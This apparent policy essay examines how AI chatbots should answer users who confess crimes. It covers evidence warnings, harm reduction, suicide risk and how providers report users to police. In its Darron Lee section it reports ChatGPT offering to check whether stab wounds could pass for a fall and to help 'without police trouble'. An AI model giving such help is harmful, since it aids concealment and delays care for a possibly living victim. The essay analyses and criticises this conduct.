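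Staying silent doesn't always protect a suspect in the United States. In *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a suspect who had said almost nothing for nearly three hours had not invoked his right to silence. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), it held that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was too vague to require the police to stop asking questions. An assistant can therefore tell any US user to say clearly "I want a lawyer and I won't answer questions". This general information is very practical, is the same for everyone, and doesn't help the user hide anything. ChatGPT gave Schaefer similar information about his rights, which was the better part of its answer.

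An assistant has two reasons to hold back tactical advice. Some of it would help conceal the crime, like telling the driver what to say about the dent. Other tactical advice is lawful but likely to go wrong. A user who asks whether to accept a police interview tomorrow may need to know what evidence the police have, and the assistant can't find out. To answer well, it would also have to collect an account of the crime, which prosecutors could read later. Heppner's reports on defence strategy seem to have been lawful, but the government could read them.

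The assistant shouldn't completely refuse to discuss lawful tactics. It can explain what a police interview is for, what can happen if the user declines to be interviewed and how to get a lawyer there in time. If the user can't get a lawyer, the assistant can explain the general rules in more detail, while still leaving out the facts of the crime.

### Is a warning about evidence fair?

The warning "Stop typing, because this can be used as evidence" is accurate, and a lawyer would say much the same. The objection is that it comes at the worst time for the victim, because the assistant gives it when a message suggests a crime, and the user may then stop just before writing something that would convict them. If ChatGPT had warned Schaefer at his first message, the owners of the 17 cars he damaged might have had a weaker case against him.

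The law generally doesn't require such a warning either. In the United States, even the police have to warn suspects of their rights only before questioning them in custody. The right to silence protects people from pressure to confess, and Schaefer was under no pressure to use an app. On this view, an assistant that interrupts a voluntary confession helps the criminal and harms the victim.

The case for the warning is that the assistant encourages users to misjudge their privacy. It answers, sympathizes and invites the next message, and many users think nobody else will ever read what they write, though the company behind the assistant stores all of it. Letting them confess under that belief would exploit their mistake. An honest adviser would correct it, whether or not the law requires this.

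Withholding a warning about chatbots also raises a question of fairness between rich and poor. US lawyers began warning their clients about chatbots more urgently after *Heppner*, as Scarcella reported for Reuters. If an assistant doesn't give the same warning, people without lawyers will go on telling it things that people with lawyers will know to keep quiet about.

The argument for warning seems stronger, as long as the warning covers only what the user might write next and doesn't suggest deleting the chat. Such a warning doesn't change the existing log, the damaged cars or what the witnesses saw. Providers could also look less like they are tipping off suspects by showing a short notice at the start of any conversation about legal trouble, although most people would probably ignore it.

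"Stop typing" is still the wrong wording in an emergency, because the driver might obey before learning what to tell the ambulance crew. The assistant should hold the warning until help is on the way.

### When the user can't get a lawyer

Telling people to hire a lawyer can be useless if they can't pay. *Protecting Self-Represented Litigants Who Use ChatGPT for Legal Advice* (2026) describes how people are turning to AI for legal help while existing confidentiality rules do little to protect them. Heppner could afford a large law firm and chose to consult Claude as well. A person with no money may consult a chatbot because nobody else will answer, and then has the same exposure but no lawyer to help.

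In the United States, people often get a free lawyer late. The constitutional right to an appointed lawyer for a prosecution begins around the first court appearance, as the Supreme Court explained in *Rothgery v. Gillespie County* (2008). Before questioning a suspect in custody, the police must tell the suspect that a lawyer is available, free if necessary. In practice, if the suspect asks for one, the police can usually end the interview instead of providing a lawyer. Someone still at home, like the driver, generally has no right to a free lawyer.

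An assistant could help the user look for exceptions. In Chicago, the Cook County public defender sends lawyers to police stations to advise people under arrest. Federal defenders can often help someone who has received a letter naming them as the target of an investigation. Some other public defenders also take calls before a person is charged, so it's worth ringing the local office. Bar associations run referral services, and many private defence lawyers offer a short first consultation for little or nothing.

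England provides more legal help once the police become involved. Anyone they question at a police station can get free legal advice whatever their income, including people who attend voluntarily for an interview under caution. A duty solicitor is available at any hour. But the thief can't use that service yet, because the police have never contacted them. The thief might qualify for a limited amount of means-tested legal aid, find a solicitor who offers a free first conversation, or have to pay.

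Rights also differ by country and state, so confident general advice is dangerous. In England, a court may hold it against defendants if they rely at trial on a fact that they didn't mention when the police questioned them but reasonably could have. "Say nothing" can therefore be bad advice for an innocent person with a simple explanation, and a solicitor may recommend a short written statement instead. In Canada, people under arrest can speak to a lawyer before questioning but have no general right to have the lawyer present during it. An assistant should ask which country or state the user is in before going beyond "get legal advice before the interview".

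### A reply to the thief

"I stole from my employer ten years ago. Should I tell anyone?" leaves time for proper advice, so the assistant can be fairly detailed:

When a user admits to stealing from or defrauding a former employer, the assistant should suggest speaking to a criminal defence lawyer before telling the employer. The user should look for a lawyer who handles workplace theft or fraud in the place where it happened, and ask whether they could still face charges or a civil claim. If the user wants to own up and repay the money, the lawyer can help them do that safely. Until the user has spoken to a lawyer, the assistant should advise them not to write to the employer, send money or discuss the matter with former colleagues, and to keep any old records exactly as they are. It should also suggest leaving further details out of the chat, which is stored and could become evidence. If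 the user can't afford a lawyer, the assistant should ask only for the country or state where it happened and offer to help look for free or low-cost advice.

The assistant suggests a criminal defence lawyer because the user might otherwise call an employment lawyer, or even the old company's legal department, which represents the company. The assistant doesn't guess whether the user is safe from prosecution. In many US states, the time limit for charging an ordinary theft would have passed after ten years, but some states pause the limit or start it when somebody discovers the loss. England has no general time limit for prosecuting theft.

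The assistant should tell the thief not to send money yet, even though repayment is what the victim most needs, because an unexplained transfer could serve as an admission. A note asking the employer to keep quiet in return would make matters worse. A lawyer can put the terms in writing and make sure that the payment covers the loss and doesn't become an unlawful payment for silence. This should delay repayment by weeks, which is short compared with the ten years that have already passed.

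The thief may be asking a moral question more than a legal one. If so, the assistant can say that wanting to repay the money is a good reason to see a lawyer soon. In the United States, confidential conversations with a psychotherapist or a member of the clergy are generally privileged too, with exceptions that vary by state. Conversations with a friend usually aren't, and the police could ask the friend what the thief said.

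## Reducing harm that is still going on

Unlike the thief, the driver can't wait for a lawyer's appointment, because the man in the road needs help now. Getting him that help is a form of harm reduction, a term from public health.

In drug policy, harm reduction means lessening the damage drugs do to people who are going to use them anyway. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, which covers research on the US overdose epidemic, defines it as reducing "the health and social consequences of substance use". For example, a needle exchange gives clean needles to people who inject drugs so that fewer of them catch HIV, without requiring them to stop first.

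After a crime, harm reduction deals with whatever danger is left. This could mean:

- getting emergency care to a victim who may still be alive
- keeping other people safe, such as a child in a house with a loaded gun
- preventing another offence, for instance by persuading a user who hit a partner last night, and is still angry, to sleep somewhere else
- keeping the user alive, since some people become suicidal after a serious offence or an arrest

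### The Darron Lee case

On the night of 4 February 2026, Darron Lee, a former NFL linebacker, told ChatGPT that his fiancée had swollen eyes and had stabbed herself. She "isn't waking up or responding, what do I do?" he wrote. Prosecutors say he sent these messages about 12 hours before calling 911, according to Law&Crime's *'Meh, ice it.'* Emergency crews found his fiancée, Gabriella Perpétuo, 29, dead at the couple's home near Chattanooga, Tennessee. Prosecutors accuse Lee of murdering her.

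Lee admitted no wrongdoing in the messages that prosecutors showed in court in March, the Associated Press reported. He wrote that he hadn't done anything and that the injuries were "self inflicted".

WDEF's *Prosecutors say Darron Lee used ChatGPT to try to cover February murder* (2026) has the fullest published extracts, with some words redacted. They omit ChatGPT's reply to the question above, which may have told Lee to call an ambulance. Lee also asked what to tell a friend who was dealing with an unresponsive person and didn't want to call the police. ChatGPT answered that this was serious but that he could "protect everyone", and offered "the safest way to handle it without framing it as 'police trouble'".

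The extracts omit the steps that followed, and the quality of the advice depends on them. Telling the friend to ring for an ambulance and describe the person's condition would be good advice, and would get help without framing it as police trouble. Suggesting a false story for the dispatcher would also fit ChatGPT's words, but it could mislead the ambulance crew about the injuries.

The replies about falls were worse. Lee asked what injuries a slip in the shower would leave, and whether hitting something during the fall could cause wounds like stab punctures. ChatGPT told him that it could under specific conditions and described what the wounds might look like. It then asked for the location, number and depth of the wounds so that it could "sanity-check whether it lines up with a slip-and-fall". An ambulance crew would examine the wounds itself, so this comparison is most likely to be useful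 to someone who plans to tell others that it was a fall.

ChatGPT did urge Lee to get help, but weakly. It said the wounds might need attention "ASAP" and offered to help him choose "the right level of care". When he said that both her eyes were swollen, it told him that this had crossed into "seek immediate help territory". Black Enterprise's *Former NFL Player Reportedly Asked ChatGPT For Help After Allegedly Killing Girlfriend* (2026) gives the wording as "get checked", which is even milder. ChatGPT also asked whether the pain was increasing, which an unresponsive woman couldn't have answered. Unless Lee had started a new chat, it was ignoring the most important thing he had told it, that she was unresponsive.

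District Attorney Coty Wamp argued that Lee was using ChatGPT as a "legal advisor" on covering up a crime scene. His question about falls in the shower supports this, because he later told deputies that Perpétuo might have fallen there. Henson's *ChatGPT is evidence in murder trial of ex-NFL, Ohio State star* reports that a detective testified to finding blood in nearly every room, and that investigators also found bleach wipes and spray bottles. Lee's public defender, Mike Little, called the evidence circumstantial and argued that nobody knew what had happened in the house. A later WDEF report mentions Lee asking ChatGPT how to clean up a crime scene, but that question does not appear in the messages quoted from the March hearing.

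In June, a grand jury indicted Lee for first-degree murder. Prosecutors dropped a charge of tampering with evidence to focus on the killing, according to the Associated Press (2026). Wamp said she would decide within weeks whether to seek the death penalty. On 8 July, Lee's new lawyer entered no plea, which the court treats as not guilty, and Lee remained in jail without bond (WDEF, *Former District Attorney Neil Pinkston enters no plea*, 2026).

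Perpétuo's family is suing Lee for $50 million, and the family's lawyer plans to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's role. NBC Sports' *Family of victim in Darron Lee murder case* argues that if Perpétuo was still alive when Lee used ChatGPT, he may have wasted the last chance to save her, especially if it told him anything other than to call 911 immediately.

According to the autopsy, her neck was broken and she was stabbed several times around the time of death, so she may have been dying or dead by the time Lee described stab wounds to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT couldn't have known that, and it should have assumed from what Lee had written that she was alive.

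### A victim who may be alive comes first

Perpétuo needed an ambulance whether she had stabbed herself, fallen or been attacked by Lee, so ChatGPT didn't need to work out if he was telling the truth. The right reply in each case was to tell him to call 911, say she wasn't responding, check whether she was breathing and do what the dispatcher said.

The same reply is right when the victim may already be dead, because a wasted ambulance trip is much less serious than the risk that someone dies because the assistant wrongly assumed they were already dead.

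The assistant should next address danger to other people, including anyone the user might hurt, and then the user's own safety. Questions about guilt, evidence and lawyers come last and should never come before calling an ambulance. The rest of the order can vary somewhat. For example, a user who is still holding a gun should put it down and move away from it before the ambulance crew arrives.

A first reply to "I hit a man with my car an hour ago and drove home. What do I do?" could be:

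> Call the emergency services now, even if you think someone else already has. Tell them exactly where it happened, and that a car hit him and he may be badly hurt. Don't drive back to check first. If you can't make the call, get someone near you to do it. Once help is on the way, I can help with what to do next.

After an hour, another driver may have found the man, which the dispatcher can check but the assistant can't. Driving back would waste time, and a driver who is drunk or shaking could hit someone else. The assistant tells the driver to mention a car because the crew will look for different injuries in a man hit by a car than in one who has collapsed.

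The driver may well ask, "Will they know it was me?" The assistant shouldn't promise that the call is anonymous, because emergency services usually record calls and can often see the number. It can explain this and add that the driver doesn't have to discuss speed or drinking with the dispatcher. It can also point out that the driver will probably be in far more trouble if the man dies. This appeals to the driver's self-interest, but it is true, and the man gets an ambulance whatever the driver's motive.

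If the driver still refuses, the assistant should keep trying. Perhaps a partner or neighbour could ring with the location. Some providers may alert the emergency services themselves in a case like this, but the driver may be the only person who knows where the man is.

### Good Samaritan laws

Fear of the police also stops people from calling for help when someone overdoses. *Overdose responses among rural people who use drugs* cites research suggesting that most people who use drugs don't call 911 when they witness an overdose, often for this reason. US states have responded with overdose Good Samaritan laws, which give limited legal protection to people who call. New Mexico passed the first in 2007, according to the Cato Institute's *With a Little Help from My Friends*.

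By 2021, 47 states and Washington, D.C. had such laws, according to a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, quoted by Drug Policy Facts. They cover only drug offences, and usually only some of them. Alabama gives immunity for misdemeanours such as possessing marijuana for personal use, while Illinois also covers possession of less than 3 grams of heroin. Some laws don't prevent prosecution, and offer only a defence at trial or a lighter sentence.

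Many states, including Ohio, deny immunity to people on probation or parole, who often have the most to fear from a police visit. Ohio also allows each person to use the immunity only twice and may require them to get a referral for addiction treatment within 30 days, as *It's a last straw situation* explains.

It isn't clear how much these laws increase 911 calls. Over more than 17 years, clients of a Pittsburgh programme that hands out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, reported calling 911 in only 16% of the overdoses they described. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* found that calls rose after Pennsylvania's law took effect in January 2015, but the increase didn't last, and the figure was below 6% in the final six months of the data. These people had naloxone with them, so some probably thought they didn't need an ambulance.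 *Assessing the impact of the Good Samaritan Law*, which simulated the effects of Connecticut's law, suggested that the law had led to more 911 calls but had not yet affected deaths.

The evidence on deaths is mixed too. The most encouraging result comes from a comparison of 3,109 US counties between 2013 and 2018. Overdose death rates were about 7% lower in states that had both a law protecting callers from arrest and a law making naloxone easier to get than in states without these laws. Laws that protected callers only from being charged or prosecuted showed no significant benefit. This makes sense, because someone deciding whether to call 911 is probably more worried about being arrested on the spot than about being prosecuted later. But the 7% applies to the two kinds of law together, and naloxone may account for much of it.

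Other researchers have found no clear benefit from Good Samaritan laws, or have linked them to more deaths. The trade publication AJMC reported on a paper that linked naloxone laws to 9–11% fewer opioid deaths, while the decrease linked to Good Samaritan laws was not statistically significant. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* associated Good Samaritan laws with about 404 more overdose deaths per 300 million people (95% confidence interval 173 to 635).

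The same analysis linked naloxone access laws to an increase more than three times as large, although naloxone reverses overdoses. The most likely explanation is that states passed both kinds of law while fentanyl was spreading and deaths were already rising, so the result doesn't show that calling an ambulance kills people. Timing could also distort the favourable comparisons, since researchers can't assign laws to states at random. GAO reviewed 17 studies and concluded that the laws may have positive effects, which seems about as much as the evidence can support.

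The effect may be hard to find partly because many people don't know about the laws or don't trust them. GAO noted that awareness seems to vary widely among both the police and the public. People who understand their state's law are more likely to call 911, but understanding may not be enough. In *When people who use drugs can’t differentiate between medical care and cops*, drug users in North Carolina told interviewers that they knew about their immunity but avoided calling 911 because local police often arrested people at overdoses anyway.

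An assistant can tell users about legal protections they may not know about. If a user writes that a friend has overdosed and that they are afraid to call for help, the assistant can tell them to call 911 now and add that most states protect callers from some drug charges. It shouldn't promise that the police won't arrest them, and it shouldn't delay the call by asking whether they are on probation.

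The driver has no such protection, and extending it to them would be hard to justify. Dropping a drug possession charge to encourage people to call usually harms no victim, but if a prosecutor drops a dangerous driving charge, the injured man may feel that he was denied justice to encourage the driver to call. A lighter sentence for calling promptly seems fairer, because it gives the driver a reason to call without dropping the charge.

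### Suicide after an offence or an arrest

The user may also be at risk of suicide. In Danish national records, more than a third of the men who died by suicide between 1981 and 2006 had a criminal justice history. The risk was especially high soon after contact with the criminal justice system and among people charged with violence. It was also higher than normal among people no court had found guilty, so an assistant should show concern whether or not it believes the user is guilty.

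These figures don't prove that committing a crime or being arrested makes people suicidal. Mental illness and addiction make both arrest and suicide more likely, although the link remained after the researchers adjusted for such factors. The records also don't cover offenders the police never identified, and many users who confess to a chatbot are in that position. They may have less to fear than someone facing trial, or they may be more isolated.

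There is very little evidence about chatbots specifically. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports on a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut by a former tech worker. The suit mainly concerns delusions that allegedly led to the killing, so it is little guide to how a chatbot should respond to someone who has already killed. A single case also can't show how common such cases are.

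If a user writes "I can't live with what I did", the assistant should ask directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Research generally finds that asking doesn't give people the idea, and the user can answer without describing the crime. If the answer is yes, the assistant should encourage them to contact a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK, or the emergency services if they are in immediate danger. The assistant shouldn't ask every user who reveals a crime, because the question would seem bizarre to someone who had shown no sign of distress.

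Keeping a suicidal user talking conflicts with the earlier advice to warn users that the chat could become evidence. Telling them to stop typing could end the only conversation they are having. The assistant could instead write, "You can leave out what happened, but please keep telling me how you are." Some of what the user types next may still interest a prosecutor, which is a real drawback but much less serious than a death.

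### Would the help still be wanted with the police in the room?

An assistant needs a way to tell harm reduction from help with concealment, because users may ask for both in the same sentence. One possible rule is that help counts as harm reduction if the user would still want it if the police were present.

The assistant can help with first aid. If the user is pressing a towel against a stab wound, a police officer would tell them to keep pressing. First aid can disturb evidence, for example if someone has to cut off the victim's shirt, but no sensible officer would object. The assistant can suggest leaving the shirt where it falls.

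Whether an assistant should help clean up blood depends on whose blood it is and why the user wants it gone. A parent whose child has had a nosebleed would be willing to scrub the carpet in front of a police officer, whereas someone who has just stabbed a guest would not, and the officer would stop them. If there are children in the house after a stabbing, the assistant can suggest keeping them out of the room, which protects them without removing evidence. The answer can also change once the police have finished with the scene, because it then needs to be cleaned.

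An assistant should usually help a user warn a victim. If a user damaged a neighbour's brakes last night and now regrets it, the neighbour has to know before driving to work, and a police officer in the room would insist on the warning. The assistant should not help a user "warn" a victim about what will happen if she talks, because that is a threat. Some genuine warnings are better coming from someone else. If the user has beaten a former partner, a message from the user could terrify her or break a court order, so the police or a domestic violence service should pass on anything she needs to know.

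Taken literally, the rule would wrongly exclude people who are simply afraid of the police. Someone whose friend has overdosed may badly want an ambulance but not want an officer there. A man in a country that punishes gay sex may need treatment for an infection but would never ask for it in front of the police. A better test is whether the help would still do any good if the police already knew everything. The friend would still need an ambulance and the man would still need treatment, but hiding a bloodstained carpet would no longer achieve anything.

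This version also separates the two parts of what Lee asked. If the police had known everything, advice on medical care for an unresponsive woman would have been just as useful, but learning whether her wounds could pass for the result of a fall would have been almost worthless. ChatGPT should have answered only the question about medical care.

Help can fail this test without being wrong. Advice about the right to silence, for example, is legitimate even though it is most useful when the police don't know everything. The test only determines what counts as harm reduction, so an assistant still needs the tests from earlier sections for legal information.

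### Harm reduction as a cover for damage control

Critics might worry that "harm reduction" will be used to justify protecting the offender. The "damage control" that ChatGPT offered Ryan Schaefer was that kind of help. The phrase "protect everyone" in the reply to Lee has a similar fault, because it gives equal weight to an unconscious person and anyone worried about the police.

An offender could argue that prison is a harm, and that advice on avoiding it is therefore harm reduction. This argument has some support in public health. The definition of harm reduction in drug policy covers the social consequences of drug use, and arrest is one of them. Good Samaritan laws, if they work, do so by sparing people who call for help some of the legal consequences of drug use.

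But drug possession differs from a stabbing because the person the law would punish is often the person the drugs endanger, and usually nobody else has been wronged. After a stabbing, the victim has an interest in what happens to the offender. An assistant should therefore count injury and danger to anyone, including the offender, as harms to reduce, but not lawful punishment. The test above already makes this distinction, since advice on avoiding suspicion is useless once the police know everything.

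Users can still present a request to remove evidence as a way to protect someone. "How do I get blood out of the carpet before my kids wake up?" might come from a parent who has cut a hand, from someone who has stabbed a guest, or from someone who has stabbed a guest and is also worried about the children. If nothing else suggests a crime, the assistant should just explain how to remove the stain. If the user has mentioned a stabbing, the assistant should ask whether anyone still needs an ambulance and suggest keeping the children out of the room. It shouldn't help remove the blood, because a closed door can keep the children from seeing it.

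Reducing harm can also benefit the offender. If the ambulance reaches the man in time, the driver may avoid a charge of causing his death. It would be perverse to let the man die to preserve the more serious charge, though someone who wants the driver punished as severely as possible might resent the lesser one.

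## How reporting works now

If the driver still refuses to call an ambulance, the man's best remaining chance may be for someone else to pass on what the driver wrote. The provider's staff could do this, and so could the assistant if it has access to email or a phone line. But police usually obtain conversations by requesting them.

| Route | Who decides | What prompts it | Does it cover a completed crime? |
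|---|---|---|---|
| Legal process | A court or agency, though the provider can object | An investigation that has already begun | Yes |
| Provider reporting | The company's staff | A conversation that its systems or staff have noticed | At OpenAI, generally only if someone is still in danger, with child abuse material as the main exception |
| Model-initiated reporting | The AI system | Something it reads while working | It could, but developers tell their models not to do it |

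### When the police ask

A warrant doesn't require anyone to be in danger, and most investigations concern things that have already happened. If detectives suspect the thief, they can seek a warrant for the thief's chats, as they could for the driver's. A warrant is by far the most likely reason a provider would give police a conversation about a completed crime.

Agencies don't always get the data they request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account data, a lower share than for chat content. It also disclosed data for one of the 10 emergency requests it received, which agencies make without legal process when someone may die or be seriously hurt. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

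To make an emergency request, an agency has to explain to OpenAI why there isn't enough time to get a warrant and how the data would help avert the emergency. Police looking for the man in the road could probably do both, but police investigating a ten-year-old theft could do neither.

OpenAI also requires legal process to be consistent with international human rights principles. If it applies this rule properly, a government that punishes gay sex shouldn't be able to make OpenAI hand over a man's messages to his partner, though the police could still take them from his phone.

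### OpenAI's referral process

Provider reporting starts inside the company. OpenAI described its process in April 2026:

1. Automated systems look for signs of harmful activity. They include classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, as well as blocklists, reasoning models and software that recognizes known illegal files.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They decide whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules or may carry out an act of violence.
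3. Staff escalate a small number of cases for a deeper investigation and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most cases end before the last step, often with OpenAI closing the account and telling nobody but the user.

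Human review matters because automated flags are often wrong. Under the invented figures used earlier, only 90 of the 2,088 scrubbed-room messages that a detector flags involve serious crimes. If reviewers pass on 90% of the genuine flags and 5% of the false ones, 81 genuine cases and about 100 false ones remain, which raises the genuine share from 4.3% to about 45%. If a company reported every case that passed review, more than half its reports would still be wrong, which is a good reason for the third step. The real improvement may be smaller, because a realistic crime story that the software flags by mistake may fool the reviewer too.

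Published figures on appeals suggest that providers make mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans, or roughly one in ten of those appealed (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the bans probably had nothing to do with violence. But a police visit prompted by a mistaken report can't be undone the way a mistaken ban can.

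The thief poses no imminent risk to anyone, so the admission doesn't meet OpenAI's test, however credible it is. The question about the phone in the river doesn't meet it either, unless something else in the conversation suggests danger. Even a detailed confession to a murder last year wouldn't meet the test if the user showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone else. Reviewers would have to read "imminent" very broadly to argue that a murderer meets the test just by being free.

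OpenAI might still ban a user who asks for help destroying evidence, since its rules prohibit using its services for illicit activity. The company could therefore decide that someone had probably committed a serious crime and ban them without telling the police.

The driver's message is harder to classify. The collision is over, but the man may be dying, so there is an imminent risk of harm. OpenAI explains its criteria in terms of planned violence, so a reviewer might not think to apply them to an injured man. Even a reviewer who did might see the message too late, because it has to get through the earlier steps first.

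The test has become somewhat broader. In 2025, Al-Sibai reported for Futurism, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it said that it does notify the police, and it had dropped "serious physical" from the description of the harm. It had also loosened its criteria so that a user doesn't have to mention a target, a method and a time. These changes extend the test to vaguer threats, but not to past crimes.

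### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's test got much more attention after a mass shooting in Canada. *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (Osman, 2026) reports that 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

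OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban her and whether to tell the police. Her messages referred to gun violence, and employees discussed contacting Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Osman cites. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" and so banned the account without referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026).

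After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. OpenAI discovered the account after the police released her name, and then gave it to the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under its current criteria. She dated the work on those criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, which suggests that OpenAI had begun loosening them before the shooting. If so, the change still came after staff had closed the case. A company that relaxes its criteria could review recent bans to see which ones it would now refer, though this would also mean rereading the conversations of many people who were never a danger.

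After the shooting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use. Ministers had threatened to legislate if the company didn't change its practices.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy". A call might have prevented the shooting, depending on what the police would have done with a vague warning eight months in advance. The letter makes OpenAI's original decision look poor by the company's own later standards, but it doesn't show that a referral would have worked.

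The public may soon be able to judge the messages for itself. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). But on 3 December a US federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the conversations in the lawsuits brought by victims, families and the province. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives 8 December as the date for unsealing them. Tactical advice and guidance on making weapons will stay secret at the plaintiffs' request.

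### The Darren Zhou case

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Florida man and former Goldman Sachs analyst, told ChatGPT that he planned to murder his ex-girlfriend. In March 2026 he wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month", according to Berrien, in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him.

He pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, according to a summary in 0dev's *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats*. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he was sentenced to eight years' probation and two years' electronic monitoring, and that his plan included places his ex-girlfriend often went.

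Few cases for a referral will be as clear as this one. Zhou identified a victim, set a deadline and described where to find her, so even OpenAI's stricter 2025 test would have covered him. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but a company could not have justified waiting to find out.

The stalking charge presumably concerned things Zhou had already done. If so, a report meant to prevent a murder also led to his punishment for past conduct. The same could happen to someone who confesses to an old crime and then threatens a witness in the same chat. The threat would justify the report, and the police would probably read the confession too.

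Neither the Zhou case nor the Van Rootselaar case is an example of a provider reporting a crime that was completely over. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't show how often that happens, because it counts government requests and the company's child safety reports but not other referrals. If OpenAI published the number of referrals, with those for past crimes listed separately, the public would know much more about what happens after a user confesses.

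### What providers' privacy policies permit

A company's referral test describes when it intends to contact the police, which can differ a lot from when its privacy policy allows it to. In July 2026, Anthropic adopted new privacy policy wording that lets it share personal data with the police or other outsiders if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for certain purposes. One is to prevent serious harm to people or property. Another is to "detect, prevent, or otherwise address fraud or other illegal activity", according to the text captured by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies.

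The second purpose seems broad enough to cover a past crime. Preventing serious harm is listed separately, so the words about illegal activity must cover something more, and reporting the thief could be a way to "address" a theft. But companies often use this kind of wording with payment fraud and hacked accounts in mind. Meta's policy, which ConductAtlas quotes for comparison, has an almost identical phrase. Even if the policy permits Anthropic to disclose a past crime, that doesn't show that Anthropic ever does so.

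The previous version already allowed Anthropic to disclose data to government regulators as required by law, including "to assist in investigations", and to other third parties if it determined this was necessary to protect against fraud. The July version applies a single test to these disclosures, a good-faith belief that they are reasonably necessary, and adds protection against other illegal activity as a purpose.

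According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply to personal accounts, while business accounts have separate agreements. Anthropic issued another version, effective 10 September, that mainly restructures the section on Korea, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

Anthropic's separate statement on government requests is much stricter. Anthropic tells users it doesn't disclose their information in response to these requests without valid legal process, except in an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death. It also promises to notify users in most cases.

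One document covers requests and the other also covers disclosures that Anthropic makes unprompted, so the two are consistent. But while Anthropic would insist on a warrant if a detective emailed to ask about the thief, the privacy policy would allow the company to send the thief's message to the same detective if an employee happened to read it first. Anthropic could remove this oddity by stating either that it won't volunteer evidence of a past crime unless someone is still in danger, or that it will.

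Separately from its referral test, OpenAI has a clause in its privacy policy that, according to ConductAtlas, allows it to share information without explicit consent when legal obligations or safety circumstances apply. Google's privacy policy, which covers its Gemini assistant, has long allowed disclosure to address fraud and security problems, or to protect the safety of users and the public where the law permits. Google says it may give a government agency information without legal process if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. The public statements of all three companies therefore apply more clearly to an emergency than to an old crime, but their privacy policies allow more disclosure than those statements suggest.

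### What the law allows

A privacy policy can't authorize something the law forbids. In the United States, the main limit is section 2702 of title 18, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally prohibits companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from voluntarily disclosing their contents, and then lists exceptions. Four of them could matter for an aftermath request:

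- **Emergencies.** A company may disclose contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This would cover the driver's message, because the danger can come from a past act.
- **Evidence found by accident.** It may give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime. The crime can be an old one.
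- **Consent.** It may disclose contents with the user's lawful consent.
- **Protecting the company.** It may disclose contents where this is necessary to protect its own rights or property.

The exception for accidental discoveries is the most relevant to the thief's case. An engineer who came across the confession while fixing a fault might have obtained it inadvertently, but a reviewer who read it because the company's software searches for signs of crime probably did not. The more systematically a provider looks for confessions, the harder it is to rely on this exception.

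A provider might argue that users consented by accepting its privacy policy. That argument would make Anthropic's clause on illegal activity much more important, but a court could easily doubt that someone who clicked "agree" had consented to the company sending their confessions to the police.

It isn't clear how far the Act protects chatbot conversations. Congress wrote it with email and remote data processing in mind. When a company processes data on a customer's behalf, the protection depends partly on whether the company may access the contents for other purposes, and some providers train their models on users' conversations. OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, but Faisal reports that the argument failed. If the Act doesn't apply, a provider has more freedom to report a past crime, and the user depends mainly on the company's promises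 and other privacy laws.

US law doesn't generally require a provider to report a user's past crime, either. The company has no duty to report the thief's confession or the driver's.

### Child abuse material and the duty to report

Child sexual abuse material is the main exception. Under section 2258A of the same title, a provider that learns of an apparent offence involving such material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones.

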